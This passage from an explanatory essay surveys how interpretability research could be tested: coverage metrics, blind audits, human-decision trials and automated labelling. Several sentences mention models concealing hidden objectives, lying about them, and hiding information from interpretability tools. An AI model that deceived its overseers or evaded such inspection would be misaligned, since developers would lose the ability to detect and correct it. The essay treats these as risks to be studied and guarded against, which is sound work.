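Researchers have built benchmarks in both ways, but mostly with small networks and simple programs. A method could do well on these and still fail on a network that spreads thousands of concepts over the same neurons. Sharkey and colleagues also want the field to agree on a few shared test networks, as biologists did with the fruit fly. These networks should be open, need little compute, be typical of larger systems, and be available in several copies trained from different random starting weights. The networks researchers use now, such as GPT-2, meet only some of these conditions.

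Interpretability research will have succeeded when a method can recover hidden mechanisms from networks with billions of weights and rival teams accept its scores. Barez and colleagues say the field still has no widely accepted benchmarks. They also doubt whether every network has a single correct explanation, since the same behaviour can be described accurately at several levels of detail.

### Measuring how much an explanation covers

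A developer who claims to understand a model should be able to say how much of it. One measure applies when researchers replace part of a network with a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder. It uses the network's loss, which is higher when the network predicts text less well:

loss recovery = (loss with the part disabled − loss with the stand-in) / (loss with the part disabled − original loss).

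Suppose the original loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.3 with the stand-in and 5.0 with the part disabled. The stand-in then recovers 2.7 of the 3.0 increase, or 90%. But researchers can disable a part in several ways, such as setting its activity to zero or to its average. If another way raised the loss to 8.0, the same stand-in would recover 5.7 of the 6.0 increase, or 95%. The percentage therefore means little unless researchers say how they disabled the part.

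Averages can also hide failures. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some circuits match a network's average performance on a task but not its performance on individual questions. For example, a network might favour the right answer by 4 points on every question, while the circuit favours it by 8 points on half of them and by 0 on the rest. Both average 4 points, but the circuit is off by 4 points on every question.

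Gauderis and colleagues propose a definition of complete understanding that is stricter because it applies to each part separately. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true but would not meet the definition, since nobody could reconstruct the part from that description. Researchers could then count the parts that meet the definition and list those that remain unexplained.

Readers can check whether an interpretability report gives the share of the model examined, the worst and average results, and a limit on what the unexplained part of the model could do. So far, researchers have calculated such limits only for tiny networks and single layers of small language models.

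### Larger models and other architectures

Many large language models now use a design called a mixture of experts. Each block of neurons is divided into smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word fragment. A router that picks 8 of 256 experts has about 410 trillion possible combinations in that layer alone.

This complicates the standard way of testing a mechanism, which is to change the activity in one layer and see how the output changes. The change may cause routers in later layers to pick different experts, and researchers then can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the mechanism they were testing or because of the switch in experts.

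Other designs differ even more from transformers. Mamba and RWKV replace standard attention with a running state that the network updates at each step, so researchers have to find out what information the state stores and when the network discards it. Models that fill in several words at once, like Steerling-8B, pose a different problem, because many interpretability methods depend on the model predicting a single next word. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have adapted some methods to Mamba and RWKV, with varying success. This suggests that at least some of what researchers have learned from transformers applies to other designs.

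An independent team should be able to repeat an interpretability result on a current commercial model and then on one with a different architecture. Most methods need access to a model's weights, which the developers of the most capable models keep secret. Outsiders can't yet repeat Anthropic's studies of its own models, for example. The result should also cover a whole task, such as a long conversation. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies cover only how a model produces a single word.

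### Explanations that improve human decisions

Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour when they have an explanation. If they predict 80% of its outputs correctly with the explanation and 70% without it, the explanation has improved their accuracy by 10 percentage points.

That would show that people had learned something about the model, but not that they would make better decisions. A doctor might learn to predict every output of a cancer model and still follow its mistakes. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to see the model's output either alone or with an explanation, and compare how often they reached the right diagnosis. It should include cases where the model is wrong. Rudin and colleagues argue that an interpretable model should help people decide whether to trust it, so an explanation has worked if it leads a doctor to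 reject a bad prediction.

The study of fraud reviewers by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues came close to this design, and the explanations made the reviewers more confident but no more accurate. A chess study was more encouraging. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and used example positions to teach them to four grandmasters, who then did better on new positions involving the same concepts. Four players are too few to settle much, and chess is unusual in that a program can reliably judge the moves.

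Medical trials will be harder because experts' time is expensive and an explanation that makes sense to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a radiologist. The radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs, and she can't learn that from a list of active layers.

### Claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent

Researchers could try to show that a model has no dangerous mechanisms by identifying every component of the network and checking each one, an approach that Sharkey and colleagues call enumerative safety. The strongest claim would be that nothing in the model could make it deliberately misbehave. Rough descriptions of the components might be enough for a weaker claim, such as that the model contains no mechanisms related to biological weapons, provided that the list of components was complete.

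Even a complete list of a model's parts could mislead, because harmless-looking parts can combine to do harm. A model might plan an attack using ordinary chemistry knowledge and planning skill, with no part that anyone would label "weapons". Researchers would have to study how the parts work together as well as what each one does.

Auditors could test their methods in a blind trial. One team would plant dangerous mechanisms in some copies of a model but not others, and the auditors would have to identify the altered copies. If the team planted 60 mechanisms and the auditors found them all, the auditors could be 95% confident of missing fewer than about 5% of similar ones. The trial would also have to count false alarms, such as flagging a feature that only detects deception in a text. The exercise that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic was not blind in this way. Methods that found every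 planted mechanism might still miss ones that nobody planted.

A more modest option is to raise an alarm when a model does something for an unusual reason. Suppose a bank's AI agent normally approves a payment because the invoice matches an order. If it approved one through a different internal mechanism, the bank could stop the payment without knowing what that mechanism was. But the bank would need to tell the mechanisms apart, which sparse autoencoders alone can't do.

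### How a theory of training could help

Several of these tests depend on what exactly counts as a feature, which nobody has settled. Researchers can't calculate what share of a model's features they have explained unless they can count the features. Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory of training could supply a definition. They call this theory "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

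They base their optimism partly on how much researchers can already predict. One example is the learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes the weights. In ordinary training, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a developer can't simply copy it from a small network to a large one. Theorists worked out how to write the rate as

learning rate = base rate × width^c,

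with the value of c depending on the part of the network and the training method. If c were −1, a network ten times as wide would need a tenth of the rate. With the right scaling, developers can find a good base rate on a small, cheap network and use it for a large one. The theory strictly describes infinitely wide networks, though, and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

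A theory could help interpretability by testing the field's assumptions, such as that only a few features are active at once or that a circuit occupies a particular part of the network. If theorists could show when training produces sparse features, researchers would know when to trust a sparse autoencoder. A theory could also explain how mechanisms form during training, which might let developers prevent some of them. Jeong and colleagues took a small step toward this by predicting part of what a permutation network would learn.

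There is some evidence that different networks learn similar internal representations, and that larger networks are more alike. If this holds generally, researchers could apply much of what they learn about one model to others. But recent work suggests that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

Sceptics reply that people have sought such a theory for decades and that the systems it describes are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues answer that theorists have only recently had such successful networks to experiment on, and that a theory of small pieces can be useful before anyone explains the whole. They concede that their theory would be too low-level to explain what a feature means. This seriously limits its use for safety, because a theory could predict a learning rate without being able to predict whether a model will deceive its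 users.

### What AI systems already do

Language models can already label the parts of other networks. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked what the neuron responded to. They then had GPT-4 use only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and scored the explanation by how closely the prediction matched the real activity. GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Researchers now often use the same procedure to label the features of sparse autoencoders, which are usually easier to describe than neurons.

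Software can also find circuits. Arthur Conmy and colleagues (2023) developed ACDC, a program that tries removing a model's connections one by one and keeps those that matter for a task. In one test on a small version of GPT-2, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC doesn't describe what the connections do, so people still have to work that out.

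Newer systems let a language model choose its own tools. To investigate a suspected gender bias, for example, it could train a probe for gender, use the probe to alter the activity of the model being studied and see whether that model's decisions changed. Models can also report on themselves. According to Barez and colleagues, models trained to disclose hidden objectives can do so accurately, but other models sometimes give contradictory answers when a question is rephrased. A model with a hidden objective might also lie about it.

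The harder problem is checking this work. Human researchers tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a single language model can repeat the same mistake in millions of labels. Another copy of the model may fail to detect the mistake when it scores the labels. Developers might then use the labels to improve the next model, which could write the next set of labels and preserve the errors.

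Barez and colleagues recommend that experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the software has flagged. For the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, this would mean 1.5 million reviews. At five minutes each, they would take one person more than 60 years of full-time work. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 5 percentage points, but it would have only a 1 in 75,000 chance of including any particular dangerous feature.

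The survey therefore also suggests planting features designed to fool the software, repeating explanations with different models and testing some of the explanations by intervention. Such checks would make automated labels more reliable, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that fully automating today's methods would not produce satisfactory explanations, because the methods are flawed.

### Forecasts and the pace of progress

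Simon and colleagues (2026) list ten open problems that they expect a theory of training to solve "in the next decade", or by about 2036. These include defining features formally and establishing how far differently trained models learn the same representations. People who are building a theory tend to make optimistic forecasts, but this one is specific enough to check. Amodei's 2025 forecast is about tools rather than theory. He expected a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035, which is later than Anthropic's own target of 2027.

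Barez and colleagues expect automation and practical tools such as probes to have an effect in the short term, and complete understanding to have one only in the long term, but they give no years. If that order is right, researchers could pass the tests for human decisions and for detecting known faults first, and proof of absence would come last.

According to the same survey, capabilities are growing faster than interpretability tools can scale. Research agendas give a rough idea of how fast interpretability is progressing. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues asked for better benchmarks, more faithful circuits and methods that work on larger models, and Barez and colleagues still list all three as open problems in 2026. Researchers made progress in between, including circuit tracing and the Jacobian lens. But in 2026, Ladner and Althoff were still testing their mathematical guarantees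 on GPT-2, a model from 2019.

The gap would matter less if better safety training reduced the need for interpretability by preventing many of the faults that researchers now look for inside models. Orgad and colleagues doubt that safety training could ever be enough, because they think nobody can fully establish what a model is aiming at without examining how it works. The gap would matter more if capable models learned to hide information from interpretability tools, because researchers would then have to repeat some of the tests they had already passed.
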